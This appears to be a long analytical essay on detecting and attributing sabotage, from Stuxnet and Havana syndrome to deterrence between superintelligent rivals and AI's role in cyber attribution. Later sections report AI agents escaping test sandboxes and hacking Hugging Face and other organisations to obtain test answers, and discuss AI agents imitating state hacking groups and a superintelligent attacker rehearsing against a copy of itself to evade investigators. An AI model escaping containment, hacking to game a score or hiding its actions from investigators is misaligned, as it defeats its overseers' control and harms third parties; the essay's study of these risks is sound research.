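People investigate a pandemic whatever its origin, but they may never look for slow sabotage. If a factory's output falls by one per cent, or a research project keeps running into dead ends, its managers usually look for worn parts, poor planning or bad luck. If they don't suspect sabotage, attribution fails at its first step, and the chance of punishment, r1, stays close to zero however good the victim's forensics are.

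### What the operators at Natanz believed

The best-documented case of sabotage disguised as accident is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes the attacks, drawing on interviews with people who took part. Centrifuges failed while the control room received normal readings, and intercepted conversations showed that the operators were mystified. The planners had wanted the operators to blame their equipment or themselves.

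Slow sabotage was hard to notice at Natanz because the centrifuges often broke without interference. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, officials close to the international nuclear inspectors put normal losses at up to ten per cent a year. With 5,000 machines running, that is up to about 42 a month, so a few more would hardly stand out. The Langner Group, the company of the German control-systems expert Ralph Langner, says that staff ran much of the process by hand, so many of Stuxnet's effects probably passed for operator error.

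Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and could have recovered from an open attack within months. The confusion caused by covert sabotage lasted longer, because engineers who don't know why their machines break can't stop them from breaking again.

According to the Iran Times, the worm reached the plant in 2008, almost two years before the outside world learned of it. A small security company in Belarus found it in the summer of 2010 while investigating trouble on a customer's computers in Iran. Researchers in several countries then worked out its purpose by reading the code. Nobody had deduced the worm's existence from the broken centrifuges.

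They could read the code only because it had spread beyond Natanz. Sanger's sources blamed the spread on a programming error, but the Langner Group doubts this and thinks it was a side effect of the worm's design. An earlier version, aimed at the system that protected the centrifuges, was much stealthier. According to *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), nobody would have discovered that version without the later, cruder one.

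Even with hindsight, it is hard to say which centrifuge failures were sabotage. After researchers detected Stuxnet around the world, Obama asked his advisers whether to stop the attacks. They could not tell how much the Iranians understood, and the worm was still doing damage, so he let the operation continue. Sanger reports that a few weeks after the worm was detected, a new version temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security dates a major breakdown in one part of the plant to the previous winter, when nobody outside had heard of the worm.

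The loss of 1,000 centrifuges equaled two years of normal breakage, so the operators must have known something was wrong. But they had no reason to think somebody was causing it.

### How long does it take to notice?

The time needed to notice the harm depends on how much results vary anyway. Suppose a factory's daily output varies with standard deviation s, and a saboteur lowers it by d a day. Over n days, the random variation in the average shrinks to s/√n, which statisticians call the standard error, while the shortfall stays at d. Let the victim start to worry when the shortfall reaches three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 740 tests. That happens when d = 3s/√n, so

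n = 9(s/d)².

The total damage by then is n × d, or 9s²/d. For a factory that makes 1,000 units a day with a standard deviation of 20, the results are as follows.

| Units lost per day | Days until noticed | Total units lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (d = s) | 9 | 180 (9s) |
| 10 (d = 0.5s) | 36 | 360 (18s) |
| 2 (d = 0.1s) | 900 | 1,800 (90s) |

A saboteur that halves the daily loss does twice as much total damage before anyone notices, but it needs four times as long. In the last row, the factory loses less than two days' output over nearly two and a half years.

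This seriously limits a saboteur that has little time. In T days, it can take at most about 3s√T without reaching the threshold. Over 100 days, that is 600 units out of 100,000, or 0.6%. A loss of that size would probably not decide a race between superintelligences.

Slow sabotage works better against activities that produce few and erratic results. If a laboratory attempts four large experiments a year, a saboteur could lower each result by 1.5 standard deviations without moving the year's average by more than three standard errors.

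The formula also makes detection look easier than it usually is, for several reasons:

- **The victim may not know what normal output is.** If it has to estimate this from past records, those records vary too. With d = 0.5s, a victim with 72 clean days on record has to wait 72 days instead of 36. With only 36 clean days, it can never reach three standard errors, however long it waits. Natanz was a new plant, and early versions of Stuxnet existed before Iran had installed most of its centrifuges, so there was little clean record to compare with.
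- **Bad days tend to come together.** A faulty batch of parts can lower output for weeks. If each day's output has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, the wait triples.
- **Frequent checking causes false alarms.** A company that ran 100 independent tests every day would get one about once a week. If it waited for five standard errors instead of three, the 9 in the formula would become 25, and the 900 days would become 2,500.
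- **The saboteur can adapt.** The formula assumes a steady loss, but an attacker who knows when the victim is checking can pause.

Even without these problems, the victim has about an even chance of crossing the threshold by n, so it could wait longer.

### Shortening the wait

A victim can notice sabotage sooner by comparing the outputs of two similar factories. Suppose the factories share the same weather, suppliers and customers, so that their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. Most of the ordinary variation then disappears from the difference between them, and the 900-day wait falls to 180 days. This works only if the saboteur has not hit both factories equally, so the second should depend on different computers and staff.

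Pooling data from many sites also helps. If a saboteur lowers output by the same amount at 25 similar factories whose ordinary variation is independent, the victim can notice the drop in 36 days, rather than the 900 it would take with data from only one factory. With so many sites, the victim can also withstand the loss of one, which is a form of denial.

Controlled experiments can reveal the cause as well as the harm. The engineers at Natanz could have chosen half of their centrifuges at random and run them on separate, newly built control equipment. If the centrifuges still on the old equipment had kept failing more often, the fault must have been in that equipment. The engineers did eventually stop trusting their instruments, and Sanger reports that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

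Auditors can look for the sabotage itself by inspecting the machinery or the code, without relying on output. If audits have a 1% chance of finding the sabotage each day, discovery takes 100 days on average, however gentle the sabotage is. The saboteur who takes two units a day has taken 200 units by then, instead of 1,800. In general, a saboteur who takes d units a day takes an average of 100d before discovery, so gentler sabotage now reduces the total loss instead of increasing it. A superintelligence could presumably inspect its own systems much more often than people inspect theirs, provided that the saboteur had not also compromised the inspectors.

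Noticing more attacks can weaken deterrence if the victim blames the wrong party for some of them, as in Baliga and colleagues' Iranian example. A statistical shortfall gives investigators a reason to look for sabotage but, unlike hostile code found in an audit, nothing to trace.

### Ten years of Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, extreme headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. More than 1,400 federal officials have since reported such symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. Ten years later, the US government still has no settled view on whether anyone attacked them.

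In *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, Lillis describes how official opinion has changed. In 2022, an intelligence panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an outside source could plausibly explain some cases. A year later, the intelligence agencies concluded that they could not link any case to a foreign adversary. William Burns, then director of the CIA, had expected his officers to find that Russia was responsible, but gradually changed his mind as they found no definitive evidence.

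Most agencies remained sceptical in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), with five judging it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the incidents. One saw a roughly even chance that somebody had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of the people affected. Another saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these cases.

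In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office said the assessments had left out relevant intelligence and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. In July, the Pentagon announced it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel. It also renamed its investigating team after the effects of directed energy, as Cody (2026) notes in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth*.

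On 8 December 2026, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) released a report from its Republican-led investigation, accusing the CIA and its collaborators at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of undermining doctors who had diagnosed brain injuries. Scribner (2026), in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*, notes that the report does not establish what caused the symptoms or whether a foreign adversary was involved. The committee's senior Democrat disputes some of its findings but accepts that officers were mistreated. If the accusations are right, they remove one reason for believing there was no attack, but they are not evidence that there was one.

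The medical evidence was bound to be hard to interpret because headaches and dizziness are common, the patients' symptoms differed, and some NIH examinations took place more than 1,400 days after the symptoms began. A few real attacks could also be hidden in the group average. Suppose attackers harmed 28 of 1,400 people, and the attack shifts some medical measurement by two standard deviations. The average for the whole group then moves by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is 1.5 standard errors. If doctors could pick out the right 28, the shift in their average would be more than ten standard errors. The National Intelligence Council acknowledged that it might be wrong for this reason, among others, because more common symptoms could have hidden the important ones.

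It also considered the stranger possibility that the first incidents had natural causes and that an adversary then built a device to harass Americans as part of a deception. In that case, the victim's false alarm would have helped hide a real attack. Superintelligent rivals could deliberately do the same by waiting for a run of genuine accidents and adding sabotage to it.

A victim may also prefer not to find an attacker. According to the committee's report, an NIH researcher asked scientists at the University of Pennsylvania in 2018 to delay publishing brain scans, partly because of "geopolitical ramifications". If the United States had concluded that Russia was injuring its diplomats, it would have had to respond or visibly do nothing. An attacker considering slow sabotage can count on some of this reluctance, particularly if the victim would have to accuse a rival that could destroy it.

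### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of sabotage could itself be a deterrent, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. A state that raced for superintelligence should therefore expect others to disable its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

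Their escalation ladder rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Covert sabotage would include degrading the training of a rival's AI so that the finished system performs worse than expected, and they compare this to Stuxnet. They point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. The largest training runs are also few, like the laboratory's four experiments, so their owner would have little data to reveal a pattern.

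Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. It is difficult to have both. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 60, would spend 20 on trying to build it, and believes it has an even chance of success. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10, so the state goes ahead. If a rival's secret sabotage halves the chance of success, the attempt is worth only 0.25 × 60 − 20 = −5, but the state goes ahead because it doesn't know this. The sabotage may delay the project, but it doesn't deter the state. If the state blames the failure on too little investment, it might even race harder next time.

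Stuxnet had this weakness too. As long as the operators at Natanz blamed the damage on their equipment, Iran's leaders could not learn from it that enrichment would lead to sabotage.

A saboteur could send a warning without admitting what it had done by causing a pattern of failures that is unlikely to be accidental. If a quarter of large training runs fail by chance, three in a row would fail by chance only once in 64 times. A state whose runs failed three times just after it had crossed some line might conclude that the failures were a warning. But it would have to attempt three runs first, and in a fast race the third might come too late.

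The saboteur could also claim responsibility. In his review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that China might insert hidden flaws into an American AI or merely say that it had. Either could stop the United States from trusting its own system with military work. But a false claim is easy to make, so the victim should discount such claims, like the unverifiable ones in Welburn and colleagues' model. The saboteur could prove its claim by revealing a flaw that only it knew about, but the victim could then repair that flaw. The saboteur could instead let the sabotage become an open secret that both governments know about but don't acknowledge.

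### Does MAIM need attribution?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including clear attribution, and may lack the other three. They write that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, or attack as a swarm with no clear operator.

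Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, without waiting to be attacked. The risk of sabotage can therefore discourage a project even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

A racing state does not need to know who would ruin its project, only that somebody probably would. This is closer to denial than to punishment, since the expected sabotage lowers the gain from racing, G. But the state does have to recognise sabotage as sabotage and believe that it would stop if the race did. If its projects would fail just as often at a slower pace, it has no reason to slow down. MAIM can therefore work without identifying the saboteur, but covert sabotage is meant to prevent the recognition that MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest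 that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but this works only if the rival notices them.

Attribution matters more once retaliation is considered. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would be credible, because a saboteur would fear retaliation. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation. This argument is in tension with their point about attribution, because if nobody can trace sabotage, the saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation and its threat becomes more credible.

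States could also try to deter the sabotage itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues under which rival AI powers would coexist by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. This would require good attribution, and the United States has not yet made such a threat clearly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems a "significant gap". *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of how escalatory such an attack would be and describes states' red lines as unclear.

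Untraceable sabotage is more dangerous when there are more than two powers, because a third party could ruin one state's project and leave that state to blame its main competitor. An accidental failure could lead to the same mistaken blame. The unpredictability that hides real sabotage also makes ordinary setbacks look suspicious, and the head of a failed project would have an obvious motive to blame foreign agents. Retaliating for an accidental failure would raise r0.

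### Can rivals see enough of each other?

A saboteur also has to know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. Either country could miss a breakthrough and fail to intervene in time, or see a threat where there is none, sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. In his example, American officials watch China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is about to build a superintelligence.

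Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it, and may happen in many laboratories at once. Spying closely enough to measure a rival's progress could also look like an attempt to steal its work. If each side knows the other might strike on poor evidence, both have a reason to strike first.

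Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even without MAIM. They recommend inspections, agreed escalation ladders and continuing talks about red lines to reduce mistakes. They also expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond.

Their answer shows that MAIM's proposals could make a dangerous situation safer, but not that the threat of sabotage would work in a race where inspections had failed or never begun. In such a race, Arnold's objection applies fully, because each side would be guessing both how far the other had got and whether its own setbacks were accidents. Delaney is more optimistic but still cautious, and gives MAIM about a 25% chance of delaying superintelligence by at least six months.

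Sabotage of AI training may become easier to detect than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. Engineers can make much of a computation exactly repeatable, though this slows it down, whereas nobody can exactly rerun a month of uranium enrichment. A superintelligence could then repeat a random 1% of the steps on separate hardware and check that the results matched. A saboteur that had altered 300 steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping notice. The check would not reveal corrupted training data, because the second computer would reproduce the same bad results. To find that, the victim would need a trustworthy copy of the data, or some other way to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one.

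## What has AI changed so far in tracing attacks?

Rival superintelligences do not exist yet, but attackers and investigators already use AI, mostly in cases of computer intrusion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. AI's effect on attribution so far depends on the kind of evidence the investigator relies on.

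### Imitating a state's hackers

Investigators often attribute an intrusion by comparing the intruder's methods with those of known groups. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes a catalogue of such methods with a page for each group. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could work from these pages and pass for the groups they describe. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.)

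They gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the profiles of five groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each of the five resulting agents attacked a simulated enterprise network and a simulated military network, once against a defender running the same model and once against a defender running a smaller model, for a total of 20 runs. The agents broke into the enterprise network in all ten attempts. They made almost no progress in the military network, which was split into well-separated parts.

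In the enterprise runs, between 55% and 80% of the observed techniques also appeared in the assigned group's profile. The share was lowest for North Korea's Lazarus Group (21 of 38 techniques) and highest for Russia's APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that victims could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that false flags are becoming "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model.

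Their experiment does not show this. No analyst tried to attribute the attacks, so nobody knows whether one would have been fooled. The headline figures compare each run only with its assigned profile. If an agent posing as Russian hackers matches the Russian profile at 71% and the North Korean one at 65%, an analyst has little reason to blame Russia rather than North Korea. All 20 runs used an agent with a profile. A run without one would have shown how much of the match comes from methods that most hackers share. The agents also wrote no custom malware, although shared code is one of the main clues investigators use to identify a group. Several of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools and built the smaller defending model.

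The experiment better supports a different finding by Balassone and colleagues, who call the traces "too generic" to tell the groups apart. All 20 runs began with the same few techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the agents later made the same further move, which was in none of the five profiles.

A good imitation could lead a victim to punish the wrong party, but generic traces are more likely to keep the victim from punishing anyone. Suppose a suspect's prior probability of guilt is 40%. Evidence that is five times as likely if that suspect did it raises the probability to 77%, enough for a victim that requires 75% before it punishes. If everyone attacks through the same model and the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect did it, the probability rises only to 44%. Each attacker then makes the others harder to blame, as in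 Baliga and colleagues' model.

In the runs on the military network, the defences stopped the agents early, so the victim saw little except the opening moves that all the agents shared. Stronger defences can therefore leave investigators with less evidence, though the victim also loses less.

These results come from one model, and Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. In a preliminary test on another system, they again found recognisable signatures for two of the five groups. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, which might imitate better.

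The finding complicates another recommendation from the same year. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (Muntaka, Hussein and Bou Abdo, 2026) argues that anonymity networks can hide an attacker's servers so well that deterrence should stop depending on tracing them. It recommends studying the attacker's behaviour instead, including the choice of targets, the tools and the timing of the work. But AI agents can share tools and don't keep regular working hours. The choice of targets is probably the most durable of these clues, since it reflects what the attacker wants, but it misled investigators into suspecting Iraq in 1998.

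### Language models as analysts

Researchers have also tried using language models to work out who was behind an intrusion. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 350 reports about hacking groups. Given a report, the models named the correct group 87 to 89% of the time. This is largely a test of reading, since someone else had already done the investigation. Given only a group's name and a short description, the models named the correct country 70 to 78% of the time.

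Mezzi and colleagues also put each question to the models ten times. The scores varied by up to two percentage points when the models read reports, and by up to six when they relied on memory. That inconsistency is fairly small, and the overconfidence was a bigger problem. For countries, the gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 19 percentage points. If all of that gap was overconfidence, the model was about 89% confident but right 70% of the time. Showing the model worked examples widened the gap to 38 points. As with the DNA classifiers, a victim that trusted such a model's confidence could retaliate too readily.

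*CyLens* (2025) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-4o named the right attacker in 40% of cases, while a far smaller model trained for this kind of work did so in 84%.

*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a Russian operation against Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Some of the evidence fitted two different units of Russia's GRU. When the researchers gave ChatGPT additional intelligence, it pointed more clearly to the unit that investigators already held responsible. One case with a known answer proves little about unsolved ones. Confusing two units of the same agency hardly matters for deterrence, though, because retaliation would fall on Russia either way.

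Newer models have also struggled with complete investigations. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the best model fully solved only 8 of 25 simulated security incidents. All these studies used models that are now well out of date, so their figures are better read as a starting point than a limit.

A real incident from July 2026 gives a more favourable picture. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of days. The leading commercial models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight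 model, which anyone can download and run.

This is much faster than the 22 days investigators needed in 1998. But the AI reconstructed only what the intruder did. Hugging Face still did not know who had sent the intruder, or even which model it was.

### Identifying anonymous writers

AI has made more striking progress at recognising people by what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an AI agent with internet access could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts with high precision, matching what would take a human investigator hours.

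By December, models could often do this from one text, without searching the internet or choosing from a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the author of each of more than 18,000 texts. The texts were all either private or too recent for the models to have memorised who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best.

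| Kind of text | Writer correctly named |
|---|---|
| Peer reviews for Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year | 69% |
| Unpublished reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference | 55% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author) | 46% |
| All Reddit comments tested | 31% |

The model's confidence estimates were also cautious, unlike those of the models that Mezzi and colleagues tested. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. A victim could act on such answers much more safely, but a model that gives reliable confidence estimates when identifying writers may still be overconfident when attributing intrusions.

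This could help to identify hackers who have written a lot online under their own names. In 2014, a researcher found a Chinese army hacker through a nickname and a photo album, and a model might now make a similar link from a few forum posts. But a model cannot recognise a writer whose work it has never read. Claude Opus 5.5, another of the models tested, was given 91 stories by unknown writers and named none of the writers. DNA classifiers have the same weakness with laboratories outside their training data. A careful state hacker would presumably have published little, and an attack by AI agents may involve no human writing.

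### Which model did it?

If the attacker is an AI, investigators can try to identify the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, using only what attacking agents did on a decoy system. Six models told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their behavior.

The method works only if the culprit is on the list of candidates, and it identifies the software but not who used it. If every suspect can rent the same model, identifying the model does not show which of them used it. If a superintelligence acted for itself, the model would also be the culprit. Even then, a rival might have stolen a copy, and the copy's behaviour could look the same.

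Models can also write in similar styles. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 which company's model had written various texts. It was right for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of those from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer of training models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. An investigator relying on style could blame an American model for the work of a Chinese one, even if nobody had planned a false flag.

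### The company that hosts the model

Most people use the strongest models over the internet, and the models run on the developer's computers. The developer can see the requests, the account they came from and perhaps how the customer paid. If somebody uses such a model in an attack, the developer is a source of evidence that earlier investigations did not have.

Anthropic described such a case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

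A witness like this may notice an attack that the victim has missed, and it may have evidence of who was responsible. It can also clear suspects, for instance if a company's records show that its models were not involved. It is less helpful with the last step of attribution, convincing others. Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check its conclusion about China. An American company's word may be enough for the US government, but another government deciding whether to join in retaliation would probably want to see the records.

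Attackers can also avoid leaving records with a model's developer by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed its own logs. If an attacker buys access to a hosted model from an illicit reseller, the developer's records may lead only to the reseller, much as the traffic in Lin's example led to an innocent woman's computer in Arkansas.

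Both practices are now common enough to worry governments. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

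Attackers can stay out of an AI company's records by running an open-weight model themselves, but the best open-weight models are weaker than the best hosted ones. A state with its own leading AI company doesn't have to settle for a weaker model. The company's records may show exactly what happened, but the attacker would hold them, or a firm that the attacker can order to keep quiet. A superintelligence that ran on its own hardware would also hold any records of its attack.

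### The AI agents that escaped their tests

In the Hugging Face case, the developer held the decisive records. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said the model responsible was unknown. It could have been a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the incident "unprecedented".

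OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they went to extreme lengths to get a high score.

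Similar disclosures soon followed. On 31 July, ABC News published *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI revealed more cases on a single day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website.

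The traces of the Hugging Face intrusion looked like the work of a determined attacker, and in a sense they were, since the models were trying to break in. But the intrusion was an accident in that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and Hugging Face could not have seen that from its side.

The choice of target was some evidence against espionage, since spies would have little use for the answers to an AI test. But Hugging Face did not know that the intruder was looking for those answers, and an attacker who planned to claim the attack was an accident could choose a target that fit that claim.

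The best evidence was in OpenAI's own records, which should include the instructions the models received and what they did at each step, but OpenAI was also the party under suspicion. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Both safety organisations planned to publish the terms of their work along with their findings. Outside review is much better than a bare denial, but the reviewers still depend on the company to give them complete records. A government accused of attacking a rival would be far less likely to allow such a review.

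OpenAI also came forward quickly, when Hugging Face had not publicly named a suspect. A guilty party would normally have stayed silent, so the disclosure makes OpenAI's account more credible. However, Hugging Face was already investigating and might eventually have traced the intrusion.

### "Our AI acted alone"

A state accused of an attack could now say that its AI acted without orders. States can already blame criminal hacking groups in a similar way. Lohn notes that governments may protect or direct these groups, and that some of their members are state hackers moonlighting.

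Press, writing about nuclear terrorism, dismissed the idea that a government could escape blame by pointing to a rogue commander. A rogue AI is a more plausible excuse, because there are real examples. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents from the two companies took unauthorised actions online. After such cases, a victim has to give some weight to the possibility that an attack was an accident. The victim also has no commander to interrogate, and a model's own account of why it acted may be unreliable.

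The excuse would be plausible from a state that regularly tested its AI's ability to attack, because such tests can require running the AI without some safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but the models were running without some of these because the test required it.

The excuse that an AI acted alone should become less convincing as more guilty owners use it. Suppose the victim starts out thinking accident and intent are equally likely. Suppose also that an owner whose AI did act alone would admit it within a week 60% of the time, while a guilty owner would falsely make the same admission 20% of the time. A prompt admission then raises the probability of an accident to 75%. If guilty owners learn to make the admission as often as innocent ones, it is no longer evidence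 of an accident, and the probability stays at 50%. Innocent owners would then lose one of their few ways of clearing themselves, which would raise r0.

The excuse also has drawbacks for the owner, who must concede that its AI carried out the attack and admit being unable to control a dangerous machine. Victims might start holding owners responsible for whatever their AIs do. Repeating the excuse would also arouse suspicion. If accidents were equally likely to hit any of five parties, the chance that three in a row would all hit the owner's main competitor is less than 1 in 100. But an attacker that could cripple its competitor with one attack would need the excuse only once.

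For these reasons, "our AI acted alone" could well become a common denial for espionage and minor sabotage, where the victim may welcome a reason not to retaliate. The denial would be more dangerous to rely on after a catastrophe, because a victim that accepted it would still want to prevent another attack and might destroy the AI whether or not the AI's government had ordered the first one.

That suggests a way to test the claim. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. A victim could ask a government to do the same with its superintelligence. The government's agreement would be persuasive if its power depended on that system, since few guilty governments would give up so much to support a lie. But many innocent governments would also refuse, and the victim would have to be sure no other copy existed.

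## Would superintelligent investigators outdo superintelligent attackers?

AI already helps both attackers and investigators. More intelligence would help both sides, so the outcome of a contest between superintelligent ones probably depends on the advantages that come with each role. Some mathematical limits also hold however intelligent either side is. Nobody can yet test such a contest, and no published work settles it, so most of the comparison is inference.

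### The case for the investigator

An attack has to change something in the physical world, and that leaves traces. Even a purely digital attack passes through machines that may record it. A superintelligent investigator could compare shipping records, electricity use, satellite images and network logs on a scale no human team could manage.

Lohn expects AI to help investigators in this way, perhaps quickly enough to allow a response before public anger fades. He also lists clues that would remain if an AI carried out the whole attack, including the motive, the location and ownership of the computers involved, and the communications of leaders or commanders. A superintelligence acting for itself would have no commander to overhear, but it would still have a motive and need computers.

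Evidence can also survive until investigators have methods that the attacker did not plan for. The anonymous conference reviewers of 2020, for instance, could hardly have foreseen that AI would one day recognise their prose. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old writing from the internet does not help, because models already trained on it keep what they learned. An attacker therefore has to defeat every method that anyone invents while the evidence survives. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new method exposes the attacker, the chance of exposure is 40% after ten years and 64% after 20. A superintelligence would foresee more of these methods than the reviewers did, but to stay hidden it would have to foresee every method that could expose it.

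Few parties could carry out a superintelligent attack, so the investigator starts with a short list of suspects. If there are three equally likely suspects, evidence that is six times as likely if one particular suspect did it as if either of the others did raises the probability of that suspect's guilt from 33% to 75%. With 100 suspects, the evidence would have to be about 300 times as likely to reach the same 75%. This advantage disappears if the real attacker is missing from the list.

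Finally, rivals may have broken into one another's systems before the attack. Lohn notes that governments penetrate rival networks and so get warning of an adversary's capabilities and intentions. A spy who sees the order to attack doesn't need to reconstruct it from traces. Lohn also warns that copying a model trained on classified information could be like stealing everything it was trained on. A stolen copy of a superintelligence might similarly reveal its plans, if the thief could read them. The attacker could protect itself by planning the attack in an isolated copy of itself and then erasing that copy.

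### The case for the attacker

The attacker chooses the target, the means and the moment, and the victim has to work with whatever evidence results. A superintelligence could draw up a thousand plans and carry out only the one that is hardest to trace. It could also wait until a rival had an obvious motive, as Iraq seemed to have in 1998. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites biological weapons with long delays as an example of what might be very hard to trace. By the time anyone fell ill, many useful records could be gone.

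An attacker about as capable as its victim can also rehearse, using a copy of itself as the investigator. It simulates the attack, gives the copy the resulting evidence, sees whom the copy blames, and changes the plan until the copy blames nobody or somebody else. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes a simpler form of this, in which someone uses an advanced language model to make machine-written text resemble human writing and evade detectors.

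A rehearsal covers only the evidence that the attacker knows about. The copy may reason as the victim would, but it lacks the victim's private records, hidden sensors and spies. If the victim has 50 sensors and the attacker knows of 48, the plan could look safe in the rehearsal when it is not. The attacker could reduce this risk by breaking into the victim's systems first, but the break-in might leave traces.

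After the attack, the attacker can destroy evidence or plant false evidence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that AI could produce disinformation to hide who was responsible. The investigator would then have to work out which evidence to trust before using it to identify a culprit.

### A limit on every investigator

Suppose A and B are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and the investigator knows exactly how likely each kind of evidence would be if A did it and if B did it.

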